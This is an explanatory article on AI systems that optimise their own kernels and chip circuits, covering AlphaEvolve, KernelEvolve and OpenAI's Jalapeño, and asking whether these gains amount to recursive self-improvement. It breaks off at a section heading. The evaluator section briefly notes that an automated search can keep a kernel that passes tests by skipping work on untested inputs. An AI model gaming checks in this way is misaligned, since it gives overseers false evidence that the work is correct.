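# AI systems that speed up their own code and chips: what the documented cases show about self-improvement

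## What is being improved, and how a gain is measured

AI systems now rewrite some of the code that trains and runs large models, and they help design the chips that run this code. Companies and commentators often describe such results as AI improving itself. This description suggests a much stronger idea, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its successor, the successor is therefore better at making the next improvement, and the cycle repeats. A faster program might be a step in such a process, or it might be ordinary engineering with a new tool. To tell which, one needs to know something about what the program does and how engineers measure speed.

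### Training, serving and kernels

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The program reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts the next token throughout enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the actual tokens, and works backwards through the calculation to adjust each weight slightly. A training run repeats this for weeks on many chips.

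Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for its users, with the weights fixed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides this work into two phases. Prefill processes all the tokens of the user's input at once, much as training does. Decode then produces the answer one token at a time, and it can't start on a token until the previous one is finished.

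Most of the arithmetic in training and serving AI models is matrix multiplication, and the chips are designed for it. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's TPU as basically a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory. The GPU, the other common AI chip, does the same job. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on such a chip, such as a matrix multiplication or attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. Training and serving run the same few kernels over and over. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) puts matrix multiplication alone at 60 to 80% of a large model's GPU time, so a lot of effort goes into its kernel, even though a good one may be only a couple of hundred lines long.

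### Why the same operation runs at different speeds

In *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), a programmer multiplied two matrices of about 4,000 rows and columns on a single Nvidia GPU, first with the simplest correct kernel and then with a series of rewrites. The simplest kernel ran at 309 billion operations per second, and the last rewrite ran at 21,779 billion, about 70 times as fast.

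Most of the difference comes from moving data. Any kernel for this multiplication has to move at least 268 megabytes between the chip and its main memory. The simplest kernel fetches the same numbers repeatedly, and without caching it would request 548 gigabytes, about two thousand times the minimum. One early rewrite changed only which thread (one of the many sequences of instructions a GPU runs in parallel) computes which entry of the result. Neighbouring threads then read neighbouring addresses, which the chip could fetch together, and the speed rose more than sixfold. Later versions copied blocks of the matrices into a small, fast memory on the chip and did as much work as possible on each block before fetching another.

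Engineers summarise this with the roofline model, which How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives from two times. The arithmetic takes at least the number of operations divided by the number the chip can do per second, and the data transfer takes at least the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. If the chip can do both at once, the longer of the two is the minimum running time. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a kernel has to do nearly 300 operations for each byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy.

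Training and prefill can often reach that ratio, but decode usually cannot. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that during decode the chip loads huge matrices of weights, uses them for a single token, and has to load them again for the next. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that in the model Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. A kernel that speeds up training may therefore not make words appear any faster for users.

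The roofline also limits what kernel work can achieve. In *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, the blogger cudaforfun measured cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix kernels, at 716 trillion operations per second on a multiplication of this size. The H100's theoretical maximum is 989 trillion, so a new kernel could achieve a speedup (old running time divided by new running time) of at most 1.4x, unless it changes the calculation itself, for instance by using less precise numbers. The blogger's best kernel beat cuBLAS by 7%.

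A new chip reopens the gap, though. When cudaforfun adapted the 2022 algorithm to the H100, the result reached about 4% of the speed of cuBLAS, mainly because it did not use the H100's special units for matrix arithmetic. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, name this tie to particular hardware as one reason kernel writing scales badly, since experts have to redo much of it for each generation of chips and each manufacturer. So automating the work is attractive even if each kernel soon reaches its maximum speed.

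### How a chip comes about

Chip design starts with the architecture. Engineers decide what the chip is for, how many arithmetic units and how much memory it has, and how its parts exchange data. They then describe what the circuit does at each clock tick in register-transfer level (RTL) code, using a language such as Verilog or SystemVerilog. In synthesis, software translates the RTL into a network of logic cells, which are tiny standard circuits that each compute something simple, such as whether both inputs are on.

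Up to this point the design has no physical layout. Macro placement decides where the large blocks, such as memories, go on the chip. Software then fits the small cells around them and routes the wires, which may number many millions. Placement matters because long wires slow the chip and use more power. Throughout these steps, engineers verify the design by simulating the circuit and proving some of its properties mathematically, because they can't fix a faulty multiplier once the chip is made. At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory. Manufacturing takes months more.

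Engineers judge a chip design by its power, performance and area (PPA). These goals conflict, since a faster circuit often needs more space or electricity. Before the chip is manufactured, PPA figures are software estimates. Estimates made after routing are more accurate than those made after synthesis, because routing determines the lengths of the wires.

AI tools now work at most of these stages, from writing RTL to placement and verification, while people still define the architecture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. For self-improvement, how soon a gain takes effect matters as much as how much of the work AI does. A laboratory can use a better kernel the same afternoon, but a better circuit helps no AI system until a factory has made the chip and someone has installed it.

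### Evaluators

Kernels and circuits are good targets for AI because a computer can score them. The scoring program, called the evaluator, checks whether a candidate is correct and measures how good it is. Jaber and Jaber describe a typical loop, in which a language model edits one kernel file and the evaluator tests the new version. The evaluator runs the kernel on a small input, then on 8 to 10 input sizes in three number formats, then on values likely to cause rounding problems. It then runs the kernel three times to check whether the outputs match bit for bit, and finally tests awkward sizes such as 1,023. The evaluator times the kernel only if it passes every test, and the loop keeps the new version if it is more than 1% faster. One round takes about 90 seconds, so the loop can make 300 to 400 attempts overnight.

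With that many attempts, the model can be wrong most of the time and still make progress. But the search keeps any kernel that passes the evaluator's tests, including one that is fast because it skips work on cases outside them. Testing a finite set of inputs cannot rule this out. Much research also has no such evaluator, so success on kernels is weak evidence about that sort of work. For example, nobody can score in 90 seconds whether an idea for a new training method will still work in a model a thousand times larger.

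### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

Suppose an AI tool writes a kernel that multiplies matrices 1.5 times as fast. The kernel has no effect on AI if it ends up in a weather simulation or is never used, though people sometimes already call writing it self-improvement.

If a laboratory uses the kernel to train its next model, AI has helped to produce AI, as happened with a kernel that Google reported using to train Gemini. This is a kind of loop, but a kernel that computes the same product faster yields the same model, apart from rounding. The model arrives sooner or costs less to train, but it is no better at writing kernels than it would have been with the slower kernel.

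For self-improvement to be recursive, the laboratory also has to turn the saved time into something that makes the next model more capable, such as longer training or extra experiments, and that model then has to find improvements that the old one would have missed or taken longer to find. Any of these steps can fail, and even if they all succeed, the gain could shrink from round to round until it hardly matters. Economic models of compounding examine this possibility. A report that an AI-written kernel runs in production is evidence that AI helps to produce AI, but people regularly cite it as evidence of recursion.

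### From the part to the whole: Amdahl's law

A kernel is only one part of a job, so the overall gain from speeding it up depends on how much of the job's running time it takes. This rule is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, though Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. He argued against machines built from many processors because about 40% of the instructions in real programs went on housekeeping that seemed impossible to divide among processors, so extra processors would soon have nothing to do.

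The derivation takes a few lines. Let a job take time T, and let one part of it take the fraction f of that time. The part takes fT and everything else takes (1 − f)T. Make the part s times faster and it takes fT/s, while the rest takes as long as before. So:

new time = T × [(1 − f) + f/s]

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Take a kernel that becomes 1.5 times as fast. If it accounts for 60% of the running time, the job now takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.5 = 0.8 of its old time, an overall speedup of 1.25x. If it accounts for 5%, the job takes 0.95 + 0.05/1.5 = 0.983 of its old time, and the speedup is about 1.017x. (Jaber and Jaber use the same two cases and print 1.03x for the small kernel, which looks like a slip.)

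The overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a function that takes 75% of a program's time. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times as fast. For the kernel that takes 5% of the time, the limit is 1.05x.

Repeating the same speedup on one kernel also yields a smaller overall gain each time. After the first 1.5x speedup, the kernel that took 60% of the old running time takes 50% of the new one. A second 1.5x speedup on that kernel makes the whole program 1.2x faster, and a third makes it 1.15x faster. To keep the overall gains from shrinking, engineers or their AI tools have to keep moving to whatever now takes the most time, which may be much harder to speed up.

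The largest gain that Jaber and Jaber report over PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building models, is 5.29x, on a normalisation step called RMSNorm. If that step took 5% of a model's running time, this gain would make the whole model only 1.04 times as fast. On the largest matrix multiplication in their test, the operation that takes up most of the running time, their kernel ran at 0.29 times the speed of PyTorch's. These were the starter kernels that come with the tool, before any AI agent had worked on them, so the figures don't measure the agent's performance. They do show that a large reported speedup can apply to only a small part of a model's work.

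The law assumes that the parts run one after another, but on real systems they often overlap. If a chip spends 10 milliseconds on arithmetic and moves data for 9 of those milliseconds, doubling the speed of the arithmetic only cuts the total to 9 milliseconds, because moving the data still takes that long. The speedup is 1.1x, while the simple formula with f = 1 predicts 2x. Only measuring the whole job shows the actual speedup, called the end-to-end gain.

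### What to ask of each case

A measured gain depends on the baseline, the existing program or design used for comparison. One of the starter kernels in *AutoKernel*, for a step that encodes the position of each token, ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch in its ordinary mode, but only 0.91 times as fast as PyTorch with its optimising compiler. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) compared attention kernels from coding agents both with the published FlashAttention kernels and with the fastest kernel available from any source. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's own library was the fastest existing option in 92 of 124 test scenarios, and the headline speedup was smaller against this stronger baseline. One group of kernels in that paper showed a 2.0x gain, mostly because slow Python code launched the old kernel, while the kernels themselves were about equally fast. The values in the input matrices also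 affect the result, and JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* warns readers to distrust any benchmark that doesn't report how the input data were distributed.

How far a reported gain can be trusted depends partly on who measured it. A company that times its own code on its own machines may well be right, but it chose both the test and which results to publish. Jaber and Jaber work for the company behind *AutoKernel*, but they released the code, so outsiders can repeat the measurement. That is impossible for most results from inside a large laboratory.

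A reported gain may apply to one part of a system or to the whole. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), on attention with 4-bit numbers, reports separately on the kernel alone, on attention together with the matrix multiplications around it, on one complete update of a model's weights, and on a distributed training run. Most announcements give only one of these measurements.

A measured gain also doesn't show that anyone uses the result. A kernel can score highest on a benchmark and never run in production. A chip design can run on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and never reach tape-out. In that case, its power and speed figures as a finished chip are projections.

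How much of the work people did is usually the hardest thing to find out. People pick the target, write the evaluator and throw out candidates they distrust. The agent in *AutoKernel* works "without human intervention", but it relies on a 909-line document of expert advice on optimising kernels. If an AI tool saves an engineer a week but takes three days to prepare, the acceleration is smaller than one would infer from the kernel's speedup.

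The last question is whether the improvement went back into the systems that train or run later models, and whether those models became better at making improvements. A source can often document the feedback with a date and a product name. To show that the later model's ability changed as a result, it would need to compare that model with the one the laboratory would have had without the faster code.

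## Company reports on production code: AlphaEvolve at Google and similar systems

In May 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system built on its Gemini models, had shortened Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent, a program that has language models edit code, runs the result and tells the models how well the code performed. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Google DeepMind, describes how the system works and how Google used the code it produced.

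AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch (2023), a Google DeepMind agent that used a language model to evolve a single short function. Google DeepMind had also built more specialised systems for finding algorithms, including AlphaTensor (2022), which searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev (2023), which searched for faster sorting routines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of code and work on any program that a computer can score.

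### The search loop

The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the evaluator, which may return more than one score. The starting program can be very crude. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The system draws one program from a database of earlier attempts, to serve as the parent, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background material from the user.
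3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program, starting with small tests so that broken programs drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and later rounds can build on it.

In one illustration from the white paper, the program trains an image classifier. The language model's edit increases the number of layer blocks from three to six and swaps the training algorithm for a variant. The evaluator would then train the new classifier and return its accuracy. Google used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of two models, to produce most of the candidate edits, and Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones.

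*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator scoring their fitness. Older evolutionary programs mutated code by handwritten rules, and most random changes to a program break it. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that a programmer might try.

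If the system always picked the highest-scoring program as the parent, it would soon produce minor variants of one idea. The database therefore also keeps programs that differ from the current best. It combines two older techniques, one that keeps the best program of each of many types and another that lets several populations develop separately.

The white paper also tests which parts of the design matter, using two mathematical tasks. Results were worse when the researchers gave the language model the same starting program every time, so building on earlier attempts helps. On one of the tasks, a search for matrix multiplication algorithms, results were also worse when they used only a small language model. This suggests that a better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements, which is relevant to recursive self-improvement. But the test used a mathematical problem, so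 it doesn't measure how much a better model would add on code that engineers have already tuned.

### A scheduling rule for data centres

Google's earliest deployed result came from a preliminary version of AlphaEvolve and concerns Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, and then it can't take another job. Engineers call such idle resources stranded.

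When a job arrives, Borg finds the machines that could run it and ranks them, among other things by a scoring rule. AlphaEvolve started from the existing rule and evolved a new one that fits on one line. Let c be the job's processor demand divided by the machine's free processors, and m its memory demand divided by the machine's free memory. Then:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c equals m and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule favors machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 5 processors and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.1, and scores about −9. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. The second machine would have been left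 with 72 gigabytes of free memory but only one free processor.

The team evaluated candidate rules with a simulator of Google's data centres, fed with records of past workloads. They tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and Google then installed it across its whole fleet. Measurements on the running system agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

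This is unusually good evidence for a company report because the gain appears across the whole system after deployment. But the gain is only loosely connected to AI research, since the rule balances ordinary processors and memory, and Borg runs jobs of every kind. An unknown part of the 0.7% goes to building AI models.

### The Gemini kernel

The kernel result is more direct. The kernel processes the matrices in blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip, and what else the kernel does in the same pass. Engineers can find it by autotuning, trying many sizes for a given shape and keeping the fastest, but they have to repeat this whenever the shape changes. Alternatively, experts can write a heuristic, a function that computes a good tile size for any shape, but this is slow and difficult.

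AlphaEvolve evolved the heuristic for one important kernel used in training Gemini. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's actual users, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. A different tile size only changes the order of the work, so no candidate could make the kernel compute the wrong product. (The white paper also reports a new way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49. That is a separate result, and the gain for Gemini doesn't come from it.)

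The new heuristic gave an average speedup of 23% over the one written by experts, and Google put it into production. Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%.

From these two figures one can work out roughly how much of the training time the kernel took. Call this share f. If a 23% speedup means 1.23x, the kernel's time falls from f to f/1.23, and the saving has to equal 1% of the total:

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

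f = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

If Google instead meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, then f = 0.01 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3%. On either reading, even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut Gemini's training time by only about 4 or 5%.

The estimate is rough. The 1% is rounded, and a true saving of 0.5% to 1.5% would give a share of about 2.7% to 8% in the first calculation. The 23% is an average over matrix shapes, and the shapes that take up most of a training run may have gained more or less. Part of the kernel's time may also have overlapped with other work, in which case speeding it up saved less than its share would suggest.

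A share of about 5% looks surprisingly low for a matrix multiplication kernel, given that Jaber and Jaber put matrix multiplication at 60 to 80% of a large model's GPU time. This kernel probably handles only some of Gemini's matrix multiplications, with other kernels or compiler-generated code doing the rest. If so, optimizing that other code may bring similar savings. On the first reading, this kernel now takes about 4.4% of the shortened training time, so a second 1.23x speedup would save less than the first did, about 0.8%.

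Novikov and colleagues call the present gains "moderate" and say the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take on the order of months. A saving of 1% every few months is useful to a company that spends enormous sums on training, but it seems unlikely to set off rapid growth on its own.

The AlphaEvolve white paper also proposes, as future work, training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, so that a model could do by itself what its predecessor managed only with a long search. This would matter more than a faster kernel because it would change the model's abilities, which a faster kernel does not do.

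### FlashAttention and the engineers' time

AlphaEvolve also worked on a version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, used to serve a transformer model on GPUs. It edited the intermediate code that a compiler generates when translating source code into chip instructions, which engineers rarely edit by hand. The white paper reports a 32% speedup for the kernel and 15% for the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, while the announcement gives "up to" 32.5% for the kernel.

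Unlike the tile sizes, these edits could have changed the code's output. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, but human experts still did the demanding work of confirming that the final version was correct for every possible input. Neither document reports that Google put the faster kernel into use or gives a speedup for the whole model. If attention took a fifth of the model's serving time, a 1.32x speedup in attention would save just under 5% of the total.

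In its white paper, Google also claims that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the Gemini kernel from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments. The announcement, published the same week, gives the engineering time as weeks, not months. The two versions may describe different things, but the discrepancy suggests that nobody measured the engineering time very exactly.

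The days counted for automated experiments may also leave out the time people spend setting them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve put significant effort over many months into finding out which constraints and scores would steer the system towards valid solutions. Google DeepMind, however, said in its announcement that most of the mathematical experiments were set up within hours. Both could be true if a first setup takes hours and one that rewards the right thing takes much longer.

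The goal is easier to specify for a kernel than for an open mathematical problem, because everyone agrees that a kernel should run faster. Even so, the white paper's acknowledgements list five people as co-leads of the scheduling project, three more as significant contributors and six as advisers.

### Google's 2026 update

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure. One new result concerns Spanner, Google's large distributed database. Spanner writes new data to fresh files and later merges them, so it writes the same data several times. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for merging, which cut the amount written per unit of original data by 20%. It also provided ideas for compiler changes that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. It took two days to find better rules for what to discard from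 a cache, a small fast memory, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

All of this is ordinary infrastructure that AI laboratories share with everyone else. The update contains no new figure for Gemini's training time, which would be the most useful number to track from year to year. It lists neural network components and synthetic data generation among AlphaEvolve's uses. Improvements in these areas could make a later model more capable as well as cheaper, but the update doesn't quantify them.

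Two companies outside Google got much larger gains than Google's own 1%. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and also improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got a speedup of roughly 4x in both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms.

The difference probably comes from how well optimized the code already was. Training Gemini is so expensive that Google's engineers had good reason to remove obvious waste long before AlphaEvolve. A company with fewer specialists may have missed a possible twofold improvement. The update doesn't describe the customers' original code, so we can't tell how much an experienced engineer would have improved it in a week.

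The update also promotes a product. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) had presented the system to Google's business customers the previous December, and the company naturally chose successes for its list.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta has a similar system for the models that decide which advertisements its users see. Meta's paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and Meta's own accelerator, MTIA. The company has more than 1,500 ranking models, which use many unusual operations besides matrix multiplication. An expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one kind of chip, and new generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months.

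Much of KernelEvolve's value to Meta lies in producing a working kernel at all, because a missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. If a chip has no kernel for a step in preparing the data, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. For one production model on MTIA, using separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

KernelEvolve's search resembles AlphaEvolve's. It builds a tree of candidate kernels and scores each one by its speedup over PyTorch's compiled version, or zero if it fails a correctness check. The language models that write the candidates include Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own. Because these models' training data contained nothing about MTIA, Meta's engineers gave the agent a library of documents about the chip.

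In a test of 160 basic operations on each of the three families, all 480 kernels gave correct results, but not all were fast. Of the six operations the paper follows through the search, two ended at about the speed of PyTorch, and a third, addition, reached only 0.70 times that speed.

On code from production, the reported speedups range from 1.25x to 17x. The paper is informative about how much they depend on the baseline, most clearly for a one-dimensional convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along a sequence of user events. PyTorch has a function for this, but programmers know that it's often quicker to disguise the data as two-dimensional and call the better-tuned function for images. The KernelEvolve team compared their kernel with both:

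| Chip | Speedup over the plain PyTorch function | Speedup over the two-dimensional workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77x | 1.35x |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75x | 1.25x |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54x | 1.06x |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54x | 4.71x |

Almost all of the gain on AMD's MI350 disappears when the comparison is with the workaround, but a large gain remains on Meta's MTIA chip. That makes sense, because an AI tool can help most where human experts haven't yet done the work, and far fewer people have written software for MTIA than for Nvidia's chips.

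The reported speedups also depend on test conditions. The paper's overview lists a 2.5x speedup for one module that combines several steps of a ranking model, but the detailed results show gains of this size only for small batches of requests. At a batch size of 1,024, which Meta uses in production, the speedup is 1.2x to 1.4x. For an operation that shortens users' event histories, the overview lists a 9.8x speedup, but the gain in end-to-end production benchmarks was 2x.

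Some of the kernels are slower than the code they replace for certain inputs. The convolution kernel ran at about half the speed of the workaround on a much larger shape that it hadn't been optimised for. Meta therefore checks the shape of the input and uses the old code where the new kernel is slower. This lets a production system benefit from a kernel that would be a poor general replacement.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, reports more than 60% higher throughput in serving Andromeda, one of its advertising models, on Nvidia GPUs. It also reports more than 25% higher throughput in training an advertising model on MTIA. The same work therefore takes about 37% less time in the first case and 20% less in the second. Like the 1% for Gemini, these gains are for the whole job, but they are many times larger.

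They are nevertheless weaker evidence of self-improvement, because advertising models don't write kernels. When Claude or GPT-5 speeds up Andromeda, Meta saves money and can run larger ranking models, but neither Claude nor GPT-5 gets better at programming. KernelEvolve has also produced faster kernels for Meta's language model Llama 3.1, and Meta can use Llama models to write the candidate kernels. This is closer to a loop, although the faster kernels don't change the model itself.

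### Failures, search cost and the missing comparison

A company's decision to ship AI-written code is better evidence of a real improvement than a high benchmark score. Google had nothing to gain from running its data centres on a worse scheduling rule, and the people training Gemini would have noticed if the kernel had caused errors or delays. It is reasonable to accept that both results are real.

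It is much harder to tell how often such attempts succeed. For mathematics, Novikov and colleagues give the full count. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 problems and beat it on about 20%. For Google's infrastructure, they describe four projects that all produced improvements, but do not mention whether there were others. Google may have tried only those four, but if it tried forty and the others failed, an average attempt to speed up its code with AlphaEvolve would be worth far less than the published examples suggest.

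The amount of compute the search used is also unknown, but it probably matters less. According to the white paper, a search can succeed with thousands of samples from the language models, and spending around 100 compute-hours on evaluating a single candidate is feasible. At that rate, a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours. A 1% saving on one training run of 10 million hours on comparable chips would offset this. Timing a matrix multiplication takes far less than 100 hours, so unless the search was extraordinarily wasteful, the Gemini kernel saved more compute than the search used.

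The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with what engineers would have achieved anyway. Google measured the new kernel heuristic against one that experts had designed earlier. Those experts might have found part of the 23% speedup if they had returned to the problem, and autotuning might have found part of it for the most common shapes. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule over an alternative based on deep reinforcement learning because AlphaEvolve's rule performed better and was easier to understand and debug, but Google's white paper doesn't give the difference in performance. If the alternative would have recovered 0.5% of Google's computing resources, for example, AlphaEvolve contributed only 0.2 percentage points of the reported 0.7%.

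Outsiders can fill some of these gaps for the method, but not for Google's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, so the basic approach evidently doesn't depend on anything secret at Google. Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that any Google Cloud customer can run AlphaEvolve, starting in July 2026. A customer could give the same kernel to AlphaEvolve and to a team of engineers, record every failed attempt and compare the costs, though only Google can do this for the code that trains Gemini.

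## Company reports on AI-designed circuits: OpenAI, AMD, Google and start-ups

Unlike AlphaEvolve's kernel, a new circuit must be manufactured before a data centre can use it. The companies that report AI-designed circuits are at different stages of this process. OpenAI has a working chip, and AMD has sent a design to the factory. Two start-ups, and a group from Berkeley and Google, have results only from an FPGA or from simulation.

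### Rewriting a circuit without changing its output

A circuit that computes a × b + a × c directly needs two multipliers. An engineer or a language model can rewrite the RTL as a × (b + c), which gives the same result with only one, and this saves space because multipliers are large. Synthesis software makes many small simplifications, but it largely keeps the structure that the RTL describes, which leaves room for an engineer or a model to find a better one.

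Such a rewrite can also introduce errors. AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, and the two formulas may round these differently, so the smaller circuit could sometimes give a different answer. Engineers can run an equivalence check, in which software tries to prove that the old and new circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. A successful proof is a stronger guarantee than testing on a finite set of inputs, which is how evaluators check kernels.

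Design tools then estimate area, power and timing. Every signal has to get from one set of registers through the logic to the next set between two clock ticks. The slowest route, called the critical path, limits the clock rate. Designers can split a long calculation into stages that take one tick each, but every split needs registers to hold the intermediate results. Moving a split to a point with fewer bits to store saves area.

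A language model can propose a rewrite of a circuit's code, read the design tools' reports and try again, but it needs those reports to catch its mistakes. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that predicted a circuit would become faster if its code had fewer dependent lines. That might be reasonable for ordinary software, but the code was in Verilog, which describes pieces of hardware that all operate at once. The agent corrected such mistakes only because it had the circuit's actual timing. OpenAI is now training a model, GPT-Synopsys, specifically to use the tools of Synopsys, a large maker of chip-design software.

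### Jalapeño's arithmetic units

OpenAI developed its first chip, an inference chip called Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. Its matrix unit multiplies matrices, and its vector unit does other calculations on many numbers in parallel. In early 2025, OpenAI's engineers began using a small model, o3 mini, to improve these circuits.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the team's estimate of the savings. Changes proposed by its models reduced standard-cell area, the space the logic cells occupy, by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier needed about 15% less cell area and delivered its result after one clock cycle instead of two. An adder became about 15% smaller and still took two cycles. In the vector unit, the models found operations that could share hardware and places where the circuit could store fewer intermediate results.

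OpenAI calls these changes "silicon proven" because its engineers have tested the manufactured chip with the new circuits in it. The tests are strong evidence that the circuits work, but they don't measure how much space the circuits save, since nobody manufactured a second Jalapeño with the old ones. The 15% figure for the multiplier comes from synthesis, before layout.

OpenAI had given other figures in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference. Tom's Hardware reported the fullest list:

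| Part of the chip | Hot Chips, August 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 10% smaller | Cell area about 10% smaller |
| SIMD or vector unit | 8% smaller | Cell area about 13% smaller |
| Multiplier | 56% better (16-bit) | About 15% smaller, one cycle instead of two |
| Other single circuits | Dot-product block 21% better, accumulator 10% better | Adder about 15% smaller |

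SIMD is another name for this kind of parallel calculation, so the 8% and the 13% probably describe the same unit. The figures may differ because the November one counts only logic cells, while the August one counts the whole unit, including memory that the models did not change. If logic cells made up 62% of the unit, making them 13% smaller would make the unit 8% smaller. But OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), adds that OpenAI did not specify the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind its August figures, and these conditions affect such estimates.

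The 56% is even harder to interpret. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes it as a gain in PPA over a human baseline, but PPA covers power, performance and area, and there is no standard way to combine them into one number. OpenAI may have used area times delay. In the November account, the multiplier's area fell to 0.85 of its old value and its delay in clock cycles to 0.5, so the product fell to about 0.43, a reduction of roughly 57%. The close match could also be a coincidence. Either way, it could be badly wrong to read the 56% as meaning that the multiplier shrank by more than half.

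### From a smaller unit to a better chip

Amdahl's reasoning about running time applies to area as well. A chip also contains memory, wiring and input and output circuits, so a 10% smaller unit saves much less than 10% of the chip. Suppose that the logic cells of the matrix unit cover 30% of Jalapeño's main die and those of the vector unit 10%. Both shares are invented for illustration. Then:

saving = 0.30 × 10% + 0.10 × 13% = 4.3% of the die

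Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that the die measures around 840 square millimetres, so the saving would be about 36 square millimetres.

That helps because the die is already about as large as the factory's machines can print. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that the better arithmetic circuits let the team fit more compute performance into the chip. If the matrix units are 10% smaller, the same space holds about 11% more of them (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

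But memory bandwidth usually limits decode. According to ServeTheHome, Jalapeño can each second do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 15.4 trillion bytes, so a kernel has to do about 870 operations per byte read to keep the arithmetic units busy. Extra arithmetic units raise that number, and while they may speed up prefill, they do little for a decode step that is limited by memory.

In OpenAI's tests on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The group considers Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison. Most of Jalapeño's advantage probably comes from newer memory and from the architecture, which places data close to the cores that use it. A few percent of extra space can't explain a gain that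 large. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI has not claimed that AI invented the architecture.

AI may have contributed more to the software that runs on the chip. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get the three models running at high performance within two months. AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI warns that these speedups don't apply to the full model.

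### Nine months or sixteen

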